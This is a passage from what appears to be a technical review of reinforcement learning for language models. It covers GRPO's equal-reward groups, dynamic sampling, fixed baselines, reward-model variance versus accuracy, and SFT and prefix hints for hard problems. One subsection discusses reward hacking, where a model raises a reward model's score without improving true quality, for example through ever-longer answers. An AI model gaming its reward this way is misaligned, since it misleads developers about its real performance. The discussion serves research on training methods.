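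Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the pass rate to 18.3%. Hou estimates that 80% of groups then produce a gradient, but this is too high because it is calculated from the average pass rate. In the first batches of two training runs, 72% and 44% of the answers were in groups that had both correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy on sampled answers still rose over 200 steps, from 21% to 47% in the first run and from 23% to 50% in the second.

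With a third prompt, containing only the question, the pass rate was 0.23%, or about 0.6 correct answers in a batch of 256. Two runs that differed only in their random seed reached accuracies of 8.9% and 1.3% after 80 steps. When so few groups provide a training signal, the result depends heavily on which correct answers happen to appear early.

### Groups in which every answer is correct

In the run by Nie and colleagues, 55% of groups were all wrong and 14.5% all correct. Before training, Koyluoglu's model failed all eight attempts on 34% of the problems and succeeded in all eight on 17%. The all-correct share tends to grow as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large-scale training recipe, reports that this share kept rising, and in the MATH run logged by Yu and colleagues the total share of equal-reward groups rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. On ALFWorld the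 total fell gradually instead, because most early groups contained only failures and the agent began to succeed at some of those tasks.

An all-correct group does less harm than an all-wrong one, since the model has little left to learn from that prompt. But it still takes as much compute to generate, and it leaves fewer groups to average over, which makes the batch gradient noisier. A single failure among eight answers has a strong effect, because GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and each of the seven correct answers only 0.38.

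*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested what happens when no group carries a signal. The training set contained only 190 MATH problems, each of which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had answered correctly in all 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished as expected, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

### Discarding equal-reward groups

Some remedies for a vanishing gradient need no demonstrations. Some of these save compute, some change what the update estimates, and others add information about the prompts that gave no signal.

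DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling. The trainer generates answers for more prompts than it needs, discards the groups that are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full of mixed groups. This avoids computing gradients that would be zero, but it requires more generation. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating three to nine times as many samples per batch. Published learning curves can hide this extra generation because, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, their "steps" count model updates, not rounds of sampling.

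Leaving aside any KL penalty, the discarded groups would have contributed zero to the update. If they make up a share $q$ of all groups, discarding them multiplies the average update by $1/(1-q)$ without changing its expected direction. Adam mostly cancels the change of scale, so the remaining benefit is less noise, as with a larger batch.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty, because hard prompts rarely produce a mixed group. The batch does have this bias, but ordinary GRPO with the same group size has it too, because groups that aren't mixed give no reward gradient under GRPO either. Each time a hard prompt is sampled, it is as likely to give a gradient under dynamic sampling as under ordinary GRPO.

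*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) reports that filtering greatly increases the average absolute advantage of wrong answers to hard prompts. At a pass rate of 1% and eight answers per group, it rises by a factor of 14.7, while the average for correct answers stays almost exactly the same. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen instead of reinforcing the rare correct ones. But the average rises because the filter removes wrong answers whose advantage was zero. The advantages within each surviving group are unchanged and still add up to zero, so the filter doesn't give any answer a stronger push.

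Results for dynamic sampling are mixed. DAPO's developers reached the same performance in fewer steps with it. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no benefit in small experiments with eight answers per prompt, where it added over 25% to the computing time per step. Koyluoglu compared dynamic and ordinary sampling on Qwen3-1.7B, tuning the learning rate for each. With eight prompts per step and eight answers each, dynamic sampling raised held-out accuracy from 40.2% to 42.5%, but it generated 137 answers per step instead of 64. Ordinary sampling reached 41.4% with 16 prompts and 128 answers per step. The difference of about one point between 41.4% and 42.5% could be chance, since each setting was run only twice.

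### Predicting which prompts will be useful

A trainer can avoid the extra generation by predicting which prompts will give mixed groups. Koyluoglu's method sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model gets right. During training, it estimates each bin's current reward standard deviation, with an uncertainty that grows while the bin goes unused. To choose a prompt, it draws a random value for each bin from that uncertain estimate and takes a problem from the bin with the highest value. The growing uncertainty makes unused bins more likely to be tried again as the model changes.

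This method reached 42.3% with 64 answers per step, almost matching dynamic sampling. But sorting the problems required generating about 304,000 answers, eight for each of 37,970 problems, while the training run generated only 16,000. The method therefore saves compute only if the developer reuses the sorted problems for many runs or trains for much longer.

Across ten combinations of batch and group size, the method removed between 55% and 96% of equal-reward groups, but this share did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. With four prompts and four answers per step, for example, it removed 55% of these groups, yet accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The gains came mainly from greater reliability. The share of problems solved in all 16 attempts rose from 14.2% to 15.1%, while the share solved at least once was 75.0%, compared with 75.5% under ordinary sampling. The method favours problems the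 model already solves sometimes, so it gives little help with those it never solves.

### Sampling more answers per prompt

Larger groups add information because an extra sample may be the first correct answer. Sampling compute grows in proportion to group size, but in Koyluoglu's runs each doubling removed only about a fifth of the equal-reward groups. In Bay and Yearick's data, 11.2% of problems had 64 attempts that were all right or all wrong. They treat these problems as ones that no group size can help with, although a problem with no success in 64 attempts could still have a pass rate of 1%.

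A fixed group size also suits some prompts better than others. Bay and Yearick calculate how many answers GRPO needs before its expected update reaches 95% of its value for very large groups: 11 at a pass rate of 50%, but 69 at 5%. Reinforce-Ada therefore gives harder prompts more samples. The cost of persisting with one prompt follows from a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. The expected number of samples until a group contains both a success and a failure is

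$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

which is 3 at a pass rate of 50%, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Persistence can thus rescue a prompt with a pass rate of 1%, but the cost soon becomes prohibitive at lower pass rates.

### Fixed baselines and the sign advantage

GRPO gives every answer in an equal-reward group zero advantage because it subtracts the group's mean reward. A fixed baseline avoids this. Nie and colleagues study one example, the sign advantage $A = 2r - 1$, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It needs no extra samples, and every group produces a non-zero update, even if all its answers are wrong.

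The earlier result that the expected gradient is tiny when nearly all answers fail still holds with the sign advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline of ½, multiplied by 2. A fixed baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so the average update is $2\nabla p$, twice the gradient of the pass rate, and it is tiny whenever $\nabla p$ is.

In the three-reply example, individual updates are large but their average is tiny. Replies A, B and C have probabilities 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001, and only C is correct. Making a sampled A less likely changes the three logits by −0.400, +0.399 and +0.001. Making a sampled B less likely changes them by +0.600, −0.601 and +0.001. These updates have lengths of 0.57 and 0.85, but they mostly move probability between the two wrong replies. Averaged over the wrong replies the model gives, the changes are −0.0006, −0.0004 and +0.001, the same as the reward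 gradient.

Nie and colleagues prove that all-failed groups contribute $(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla p$ to the expected update. At a pass rate of 0.001 with eight answers per group, this is about half of the total $2\nabla p$. The other half comes from mixed groups, which make up only 0.8% of all groups, so on average a mixed group contributes about 126 times as much as an all-failed one. As with MaxRL, learning from all-failed groups makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't identify a correct one.

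Nie and colleagues got higher scores with a fixed baseline than with the group mean. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps with four answers per group. The untrained model scored 25.5%, training with group-mean advantages gave 28.4%, and training with the sign advantage, which uses a fixed baseline, gave 73.8%, averaged over seven runs. With eight answers per group, the group-mean version reached 81.7% and the sign version reached 85.8%.

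The gap of 45 points probably overstates the effect. In a separate test on 200 GSM8K questions, with sampled answers of up to 512 tokens, the same untrained model scored 81.4%, the group-mean model 85.3% and the sign model 93.2%. The low scores in the main test may therefore reflect answer format or length more than ability to solve the problems. The improvement also didn't carry over reliably. On MATH-500, the models trained with eight answers per group scored 29.3% with the sign advantage and 32.3% without it, and a weaker model with 2 billion parameters gained nothing on GSM8K.

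*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with either a fixed 0, so that only correct answers count, or a fixed 1, so that only wrong answers count. On science questions, both performed about as well as the group mean, as the theory predicts when batches are large enough to average out the noise. Noise can still be a serious problem when wrong answers dominate the updates. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), two such runs had identical settings, but one stayed fairly stable while the other collapsed after about 78 steps.

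A more accurate baseline reduces this noise by moving advantages back toward zero. Single-stream Policy Optimization tracks each prompt's pass rate during training and uses it as the baseline. If the model has always failed on a prompt, the baseline approaches 0, and so does the advantage of another failure.

### Advantages based on entropy

Some methods use the model's own probabilities to score tokens in groups where every answer gets the same reward. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier method, RL-ZVP, that calculates advantages from each token's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible tokens. Their own method, EP-GRPO, compares the model's token probabilities with those of a reference model. When all rewards in a group are equal, the shared reward determines whether EP-GRPO encourages or discourages the answers, and the comparison determines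 how strongly it does so for each token. If the answers are all wrong, it most strongly penalizes tokens to which the model gives a higher probability than the reference model does.

Weighting tokens by their uncertainty requires no extra answers, but the update no longer follows the gradient of expected reward. The weights depend on the sampled tokens, so their effect doesn't average out as a fixed baseline's does. The weighting may still help if uncertain tokens tend to mark the decisions that matter. On MATH problems, Yu and colleagues replaced 5% of an answer's tokens at random, and accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as far when these were the most uncertain tokens as when they were the least uncertain.

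EP-GRPO outperformed GRPO on mathematics benchmarks, but it also changes how credit is assigned in groups with mixed rewards, so its overall gain doesn't measure the value of training on equal-reward groups. When every answer in a group is wrong, the entropies and probabilities can suggest where the model was unsure, but they contain no new evidence about what it should have written there.

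## Does a more accurate reward model give a stronger gradient?

When no verifier can check the answers, a reward model supplies the rewards. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. But the strength of the gradient depends on how much the reward model's scores vary across the answers the language model is likely to give. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give those answers almost the same score.

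### Ranking and separation

A reward model's accuracy counts a pair as correct whether the preferred answer scores 0.01 or 3 higher than the rejected one. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half. The loss that trains the model on comparisons falls as the preferred answer's lead grows, from 0.688 for a lead of 0.01 to 0.049 for a lead of 3. Training therefore pushes scores apart, but only on the pairs in the dataset, whose answers often come from other language models.

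In this example, the three-reply model again produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The last column gives the initial rise in true expected reward per unit of learning rate.

| Reward model | Scores of A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward standard deviation | Gradient length | Rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well separated | 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.246 | 0.170 | 0.029 |
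| Compressed | 0, 0.01, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.032 | 0.0037 | 0.0006 |
| Inaccurate | 0, 1, 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.490 | 0.339 | 0.057 |

The compressed model ranks the replies perfectly and uses the same range of scores as the well-separated one, but its gradient is 45 times smaller because A and B make up nearly all of the language model's replies. Training with the inaccurate model initially raises the true reward about 96 times as fast as training with the compressed one. It does so by moving probability from A to B, but it would never move probability to C, so the true reward can't exceed 0.5.

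### How variance limits the speed of training

As mentioned earlier, Razin, Wang and colleagues proved that low reward variance makes training slow. To state their bound exactly, let $t_\gamma$ be the time that gradient flow needs to raise the expected reward on some prompt by $\gamma$. For rewards between −1 and 1 and any language model with a softmax output,

$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{C}{8L^2J^2}\;\overline{\text{Var}}^{\,-1/3}$$

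Here $\overline{\text{Var}}$ is the initial variance of the reward model's scores, averaged over the training prompts. $L$ is the maximum answer length, and $J$ is the largest Jacobian norm before $t_\gamma$. Without a KL penalty, $C = 1-e^{-\gamma/9}$. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by 10. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

To rule out a gradient that starts small but grows quickly, the proof limits how fast the variance can rise. The variance's rate of change is at most the length of its own gradient, which is limited by a multiple of the variance, times the length of the objective's gradient, which is limited by a multiple of $\overline{\text{Var}}^{1/3}$. Together these give

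$$\frac{d\,\overline{\text{Var}}}{dt} \le 24L^2J^2\;\overline{\text{Var}}^{\,4/3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \overline{\text{Var}}(t)^{-1/3} \ge \overline{\text{Var}}(0)^{-1/3} - 8L^2J^2\,t$$

The variance therefore stays bounded until $t$ gets close to $\overline{\text{Var}}(0)^{-1/3}/(8L^2J^2)$, and the parameters can move very little in times well short of that. However, $J$ could grow during training in a deep network, which would loosen the bound.

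### A perfect ranking can teach arbitrarily slowly

To show that one reward model makes training faster than another, Razin, Wang and colleagues also need upper bounds on training time, which are much harder to prove. For these bounds they assume exact gradients and a tabular policy, where every answer to every prompt has its own logit, as in the three-reply example.

Under these assumptions, for any initial policy and any length of time, some perfectly accurate reward model takes longer than that to raise the true reward by a given amount. Such a model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all answers with non-negligible probability. A reward model that ranks almost every pair incorrectly can achieve the same increase in a time proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the initial probability of one sufficiently good answer. It scores that answer far above the rest and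 ranks the rest backwards. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. Training can still be slow, since $1/p$ is a million if the good answer has a probability of one in a million.

The best reward model also depends on the language model. Suppose two answers are both good, but one reward model gives 1 only to the first answer, another gives 1 only to the second, and both give −1 to everything else. A language model that already produces the first answer fairly often, and the second hardly ever, learns quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a language model that produces the second answer fairly often and the first hardly ever. In the proof, both language models start with the same true reward.

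Accuracy matters more in best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Tests on language models

Razin, Wang and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judgment as an inexpensive measure of true reward. They finetuned Pythia-2.8B on demonstrations, then trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The five differed in the share of training prompts, from 0% to 100%, whose comparisons were between Pythia's own answers (on-policy pairs). For the remaining prompts, the answers came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks answers to the same prompt.

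They normalised each reward model's scores by the standard deviation of those scores over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. Each variance below is therefore roughly the fraction of the total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which a baseline removes.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
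|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training used RLOO with two answers per prompt. The shrunk ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even the unmodified ArmoRM raised it more slowly than a learned reward model did over the first couple of epochs, although ArmoRM's own score was the true reward. The learned models' advantage faded with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell.

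Razin, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller language model, different SFT data and a different stand-in for the true reward. The table gives Pearson correlations with the reward gained after one epoch, which covered half the prompts.

| Setting | Variance and training reward | Variance and true reward | On-policy accuracy and true reward | Variance and accuracy averaged, and true reward |
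|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, SFT on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, other true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The correlations with the training reward are less impressive than they look, because a reward model that spreads its scores twice as widely as another shows twice the gain for the same change in the language model. The correlations with true reward don't have this problem, but most are modest, and each is based on only a few reward models, including the artificial one. The best predictor in all four settings combines variance with accuracy, as one would expect from the theory.

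Another experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train six language models with up to about 3 billion. For each of the three language models with about a billion parameters, a different reward model gave the largest true gain. For the three larger language models, the largest gain always came from the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark. For one of those three, though, the differences among all four reward models were within the error bars. In theory, the best reward model depends on the language model, but these runs only partly support that.

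Related experiments mostly agree that reward variance matters. In small controlled problems, *Learning from Failures* (2026) finds that the gain over an SFT policy grows as reward variance increases and shrinks as the SFT term is given more weight. *p1* (2026) trains a model to write better system prompts. When it optimised prompts for ten competition problems, one at a time, the improvement rose linearly with the variance in reward among system prompts. The study subtracts the variance from sampling different responses to the same system prompt, because that variance does not help the optimiser choose between prompts.

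### High variance at the start is not enough

*MMR1* (2025) proves a lower bound on expected improvement that rises with reward variance. Such a bound has to assume something about the policy, because high reward variance alone doesn't guarantee a large gradient. For example, a tabular policy with a million equally likely answers, half with reward 1 and half with reward 0, has a reward standard deviation of 0.5 but a gradient of length only 0.0005.

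Reward variance can also start high and then collapse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers a case where the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and bad ones −1. As in Mei and Osband's example, a policy that starts out strongly favouring the mediocre answer gets stuck on it, and its rewards are then nearly all equal. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 prevents this. Suppose the best, mediocre and bad answers start with probabilities of 1%, 92% and 7%. The variance is 0.21 with the true rewards and only 0.04 with the wrong ones, but the best answer initially loses probability under the true rewards and gains it under the wrong ones.

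Shang and colleagues found the same effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in one answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that met both taught it both. With other pairs of constraints, partial credit worked better.

They also tried to make accuracy a better measure by ignoring any ranking error where the wrongly preferred answer scores below the language model's average, since training will make that answer less likely anyway. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the modified measure usually predicted the true gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

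### Does rescaling the rewards help?

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but this is not an easy fix for low variance because it scales every prompt's reward gradient equally, as a higher learning rate would. Apart from that, it mainly weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before. They point out that rescaling also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient.

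GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a stronger answer because it acts on each prompt separately. In the three-reply example, a group containing only As and Bs gets the same advantages whether B leads by 0.01 or by 0.5. The division would also undo the shrinking of ArmoRM's scores on half the prompts, apart from the effect of the small constant that implementations add to the denominator. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so training with that reward model is slow partly because of the choice of algorithm.

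Razin, Wang and colleagues ran GRPO with the four public reward models, again with two answers per prompt. In a group of two, GRPO's advantages have the same size however small the gap in scores, so only which answer scores higher matters. On Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest gain in true reward, 0.131 compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the others. On two Llama models, the four reward models gave similar gains.

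GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores fails when the reward model's errors don't shrink along with the real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality plus an error of variance $\tau^2$. If $\tau = 0.1$, about 99% of the variance in scores comes from true quality on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 1, but only 20% does on a prompt where that standard deviation is 0.05. GRPO gives both prompts advantages of the same overall size. Without the division, the second prompt's advantages would be about a ninth as large as the first's.

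In that paper's experiments with a reward model trained on comparisons, dropping the division improved the quality and diversity of the answers. With sparse, noise-free rewards, it made little difference. Consistent with this, *RAGEN-2* proves that with GRPO's division, the mean squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate has a lower bound proportional to $1/\text{Var}$.

Very small spreads in reward are common in practice. When training a model for document search, *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) found that rewards varied very little within many groups, and that GRPO scaled even standard deviations below 0.02 up to 1. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation worked better. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports the same problem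 with two popular image reward models, which give very similar scores to all images for one prompt. After this division, training optimizes for tiny differences in score, and the score keeps rising while the images get worse.

So the division can restore the signal only if the reward model has learned to distinguish the responses but scores them too close together.

### Training reward models to separate answers

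Razin, Wang and colleagues leave open how best to train a reward model to produce higher reward variance. They suggest requiring a larger margin between preferred and rejected answers, and note that combining several reward models makes it less likely that all of them give low variance on the same prompt. A margin helps only if it separates answers the language model gives. For example, a reward model might score every correct proof at least 3 points above every wrong one, but this margin adds nothing to the gradient if the language model writes only wrong proofs.

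Their experiment suggests that collecting comparisons between the language model's own answers is a more direct method. Going from 0% to 100% on-policy pairs doubled the reward variance and raised on-policy accuracy from 58.7% to 66.0%. When SFT had already used UltraFeedback's answers, the variance hardly changed, presumably because the model then wrote answers like those in the dataset.

Developers can also keep the reward model and choose prompts on which it gives the answers clearly different scores. MMR1 does this for reasoning about images. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a similar idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It selects the prompts where the predicted preference varies most between pairs of answers. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback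 prompts by this measure gave a better model than training on all of them.

### When high variance leads to reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while damaging, what the reward was supposed to measure. Writing the reward model's score as true reward plus error splits its gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla V_{\text{model}} = \nabla V_{\text{true}} + \nabla V_{\text{error}}$$

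If much of the variance comes from errors, the second part can be large, and training moves quickly towards answers the reward model overrates. Independent errors partly average out over many answers, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, pushes in the same direction at every step.

Of the four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy (64%) on Pythia-2.8B. Training with it raised its own score by 0.583 but the true reward by only 0.094. Training with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the most effective reward model, raised its own score by only 0.288 but the true reward by 0.167.

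A reward model's benchmark accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well a language model trained with it will perform. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar benchmark results. The training reward climbed steadily under both, but one language model kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model led to longer and longer answers, whereas a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. It also found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better language model.

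Low variance can't fully explain why benchmarks predict so poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how three benchmarks of personal preferences ranked reward models with how well those models performed in use. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 for PPO, and 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26 for best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N depends only on how a reward model orders the sampled answers, so its low correlations suggest that the benchmarks also test ordering on the wrong set of answers.

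## How can reward training start on tasks the model never solves?

If every answer the model samples is equally bad, neither a better reward model nor a different weighting of prompts helps. Training has to change which answers the model samples, and developers usually do this with demonstrations. They can train the model on demonstrations before reward training starts, or show it part of one during reward training.

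A task the model "never solves" is usually one it did not solve in the attempts we made. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in all 128 attempts. On fresh samples, the same model had an average pass rate of 0.57% on them. A model has a 48% chance of failing a problem with that pass rate 128 times in a row, so many of these problems were very hard for the model but not impossible. Ordinary GRPO eventually raised the pass rate to 13.6%.

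### A short phase of supervised finetuning

On NarrativeQA, running SFT before PPO raised the final training reward from 0.101 to 0.537. Part of that gain comes from SFT itself, because imitating good answers raises the reward directly. Razin and colleagues therefore also measured how much PPO raised the reward above that of its starting model. This increase was roughly 5 to 18 times as large after SFT as without it.

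Once supervised finetuning (SFT) has taught a model to answer the question instead of continuing the passage, some of its answers earn higher rewards than others, and PPO can reinforce the better ones. After SFT, far fewer inputs had a reward standard deviation near zero.

In the two-label example from earlier, a small amount of SFT is enough to get reward training started. From a pass rate of 0.1%, reward training alone takes 506 units of time to reach 50%. If SFT first raises the pass rate to 10%, which takes 2.4 units, reward training takes only 6.6 more to reach 50%.

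SFT can also help on inputs that have no demonstration. On NarrativeQA, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT when SFT used only 40% of the usual steps and demonstrations for 1% of the inputs. This makes sense if the model mainly had to learn what kind of output the task requires. In Hou's experiment with OLMo-2, three worked examples in the prompt greatly raised the pass rate without any training, which supports this explanation.

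A model that writes well-formed but wrong proofs has a different problem, and a few demonstrations may not fix it. Razin and colleagues also used very small models, so their 1% figure can't be used to estimate how many demonstrations a current reasoning model needs.

### When supervised finetuning goes on too long

More SFT can worsen the results of later reward training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems, saved the model after different numbers of passes over the data, and ran 400 steps of GRPO from each saved version. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last column comes from a fuller evaluation with 128 samples per problem.

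| Passes over SFT data | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO | Change in pass@10 due to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | −6.7 points |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | −1.7 points |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | −6.1 points |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | −11.0 points |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | −14.8 points |

The model with the highest pass@1 after SFT was the worst starting point for GRPO. Long SFT concentrates probability on a few answers per problem, which can push individual pass rates towards 0 or 1. Average accuracy can then rise while fewer groups of sampled answers contain both right and wrong ones.

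In one run, the pass rate of the model with the most SFT fell from about 19% to 2% by step 200 of GRPO, when an estimated 85% of groups were equal-reward. That estimate comes from applying the formula to the pass rate on 40 evaluation problems, so it is only a rough guide to the training groups. A missing gradient also can't explain why the pass rate fell. The paper suggests leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay, which seems a weak explanation for such a large drop.

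In the fuller evaluation, GRPO lowered pass@10 after every amount of SFT tested, even a single pass. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started at a pass rate of 35% to 41%, GRPO improved all four versions slightly and the amount of SFT hardly mattered. Overtraining seems most dangerous when the pass rate is low, which is also when developers most need SFT. Neither a KL penalty nor label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions during SFT, fixed the overtrained Qwen model. Measuring entropy as well as pass@1 before choosing a starting point is therefore an easy precaution.

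### Teaching several ways to solve a problem

SFT narrows a model less if the data contain several solutions to each problem. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.2 3B in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*. Mid-training is an extra stage between pretraining and the final finetuning, and here it uses the ordinary SFT loss.

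In one experiment, researchers prompted a model to solve GSM8K problems with up to 64 approaches from George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards. For each problem and approach, they sampled 128 answers, discarded the wrong ones, and used a reward model to pick the one that best followed the approach. They trained the model on the selected answers before starting GRPO.

Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, GRPO alone lowered pass@64 from 46.3% to 44.2%. Mid-training on 16 approaches per problem instead raised it to 47.7%, and GRPO then raised it to 48.1%. So nearly all of the pass@64 gain came from starting GRPO with more variety and keeping it. STaR, which trains on one correct solution per problem, gave the best pass@1 before GRPO but a pass@64 of only 45.7% after it.

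Variety also affects how far one reward update can move the model. When the model samples a token that already has probability 0.99, the update changes that probability by about 0.0001 times the learning rate times the advantage. If four tokens are equally likely, the multiplier is about 0.19 instead of 0.0001. When an answer fails, the update moves probability from the sampled tokens to other likely ones. This helps if those other tokens begin valid approaches, but in the three-reply example it mostly moved probability from one wrong reply to another.

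GRPO, by contrast, seems to lead the model to combine approaches. A language model judge found more than one approach in 7 of 30 answers (23.3%) after mid-training and 17 of 30 (56.7%) after GRPO. This is a small sample, with one answer for each AIME 2024 problem.

With the training set fixed at 7,408 solutions, training on 16 approaches to each of 463 problems worked about 7% better than training on one solution to each of 7,408 problems. When RRV and colleagues trained on varied approaches that ended in wrong answers, GRPO did worse on all six benchmarks than with no mid-training. The need for correct solutions limits the method on the hardest tasks, because the model has to produce them itself.

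### Starting from a partial solution

A demonstration can help reward training even if the model never imitates it. POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), the method of Qu and colleagues, uses the beginning of a human-written solution as a hint:

1. Cut the solution at several evenly spaced points.
2. Let the untrained model continue from each cut, and keep the shortest beginning, or prefix, from which it reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, take a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
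3. Put the problem and the prefix in the prompt, and instruct the model to study the partial solution and complete it.
4. Run GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without the prefix.

The prefix is part of the prompt, so only the tokens the model writes receive a gradient, weighted by the answer's advantage as usual.

In the earlier example, the model gets each of the answer's ten tokens right with probability 0.1, so it gets the whole answer right with probability $10^{-10}$. If we supply the first nine tokens as a prefix, the pass rate is 0.1, and the model can learn the tenth from reward training. Once it has, we supply only eight, and the pass rate is again about 0.1. If we keep shortening the prefix this way, the model needs about 100 samples in total to get a first success at all ten positions, compared with about ten billion to get the whole answer right once without a prefix.

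POPE keeps one prefix per problem instead of working backwards. Success from that prefix doesn't directly make the model more likely to write the prefix unaided. If every partial answer had its own logits, as in a tabular policy, training with the prefix would not improve performance on the original problem at all.

The transfer from hinted to unhinted problems has to come from shared parameters. Qu and colleagues explain it by reasoning models' tendency to restate what they have been given, check it, and go back to earlier steps. A successful answer to the hinted problem therefore often contains the model's own version of steps near the start of the solution, and those tokens do receive gradient. Without the hint, the model then only has to reach a point from which it has learned to finish.

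They tested this explanation by instructing the model not to repeat or refer to the partial solution. The model then solved more problems with the partial solution but fewer without it, as the explanation predicts.

The table compares POPE with alternatives on the 256 hard training problems and on AIME 2025. All figures are percentages, and the model received no hints during evaluation.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
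|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT on prefixes with the model's own completions | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| GRPO, with 256 easier problems | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 |
| POPE, with 256 easier problems | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 |
| GRPO, with 1,000 easier problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 |
| POPE, with 1,000 easier problems | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 |

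On the hard problems alone, POPE has a modest advantage over GRPO when the model gets one attempt per problem, and a larger one when it gets 16. POPE mostly increased the number of problems the model solves occasionally but not reliably.

Imitating the full human solutions did much worse and also lowered the model's performance on AIME. Human solutions are short and polished, unlike the long reasoning this model had learned to produce. Qu and colleagues describe both SFT baselines as followed by reward training, but they separately report the effect of adding reward training, so these results may be for SFT alone. In that separate test, reward training after SFT solved barely more of the hard problems than ordinary GRPO did.

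### Why easier problems may not help

A curriculum is another way to get a first reward without showing the model any solutions. The model is trained on problems it sometimes solves, in the hope that the skills carry over to harder ones.

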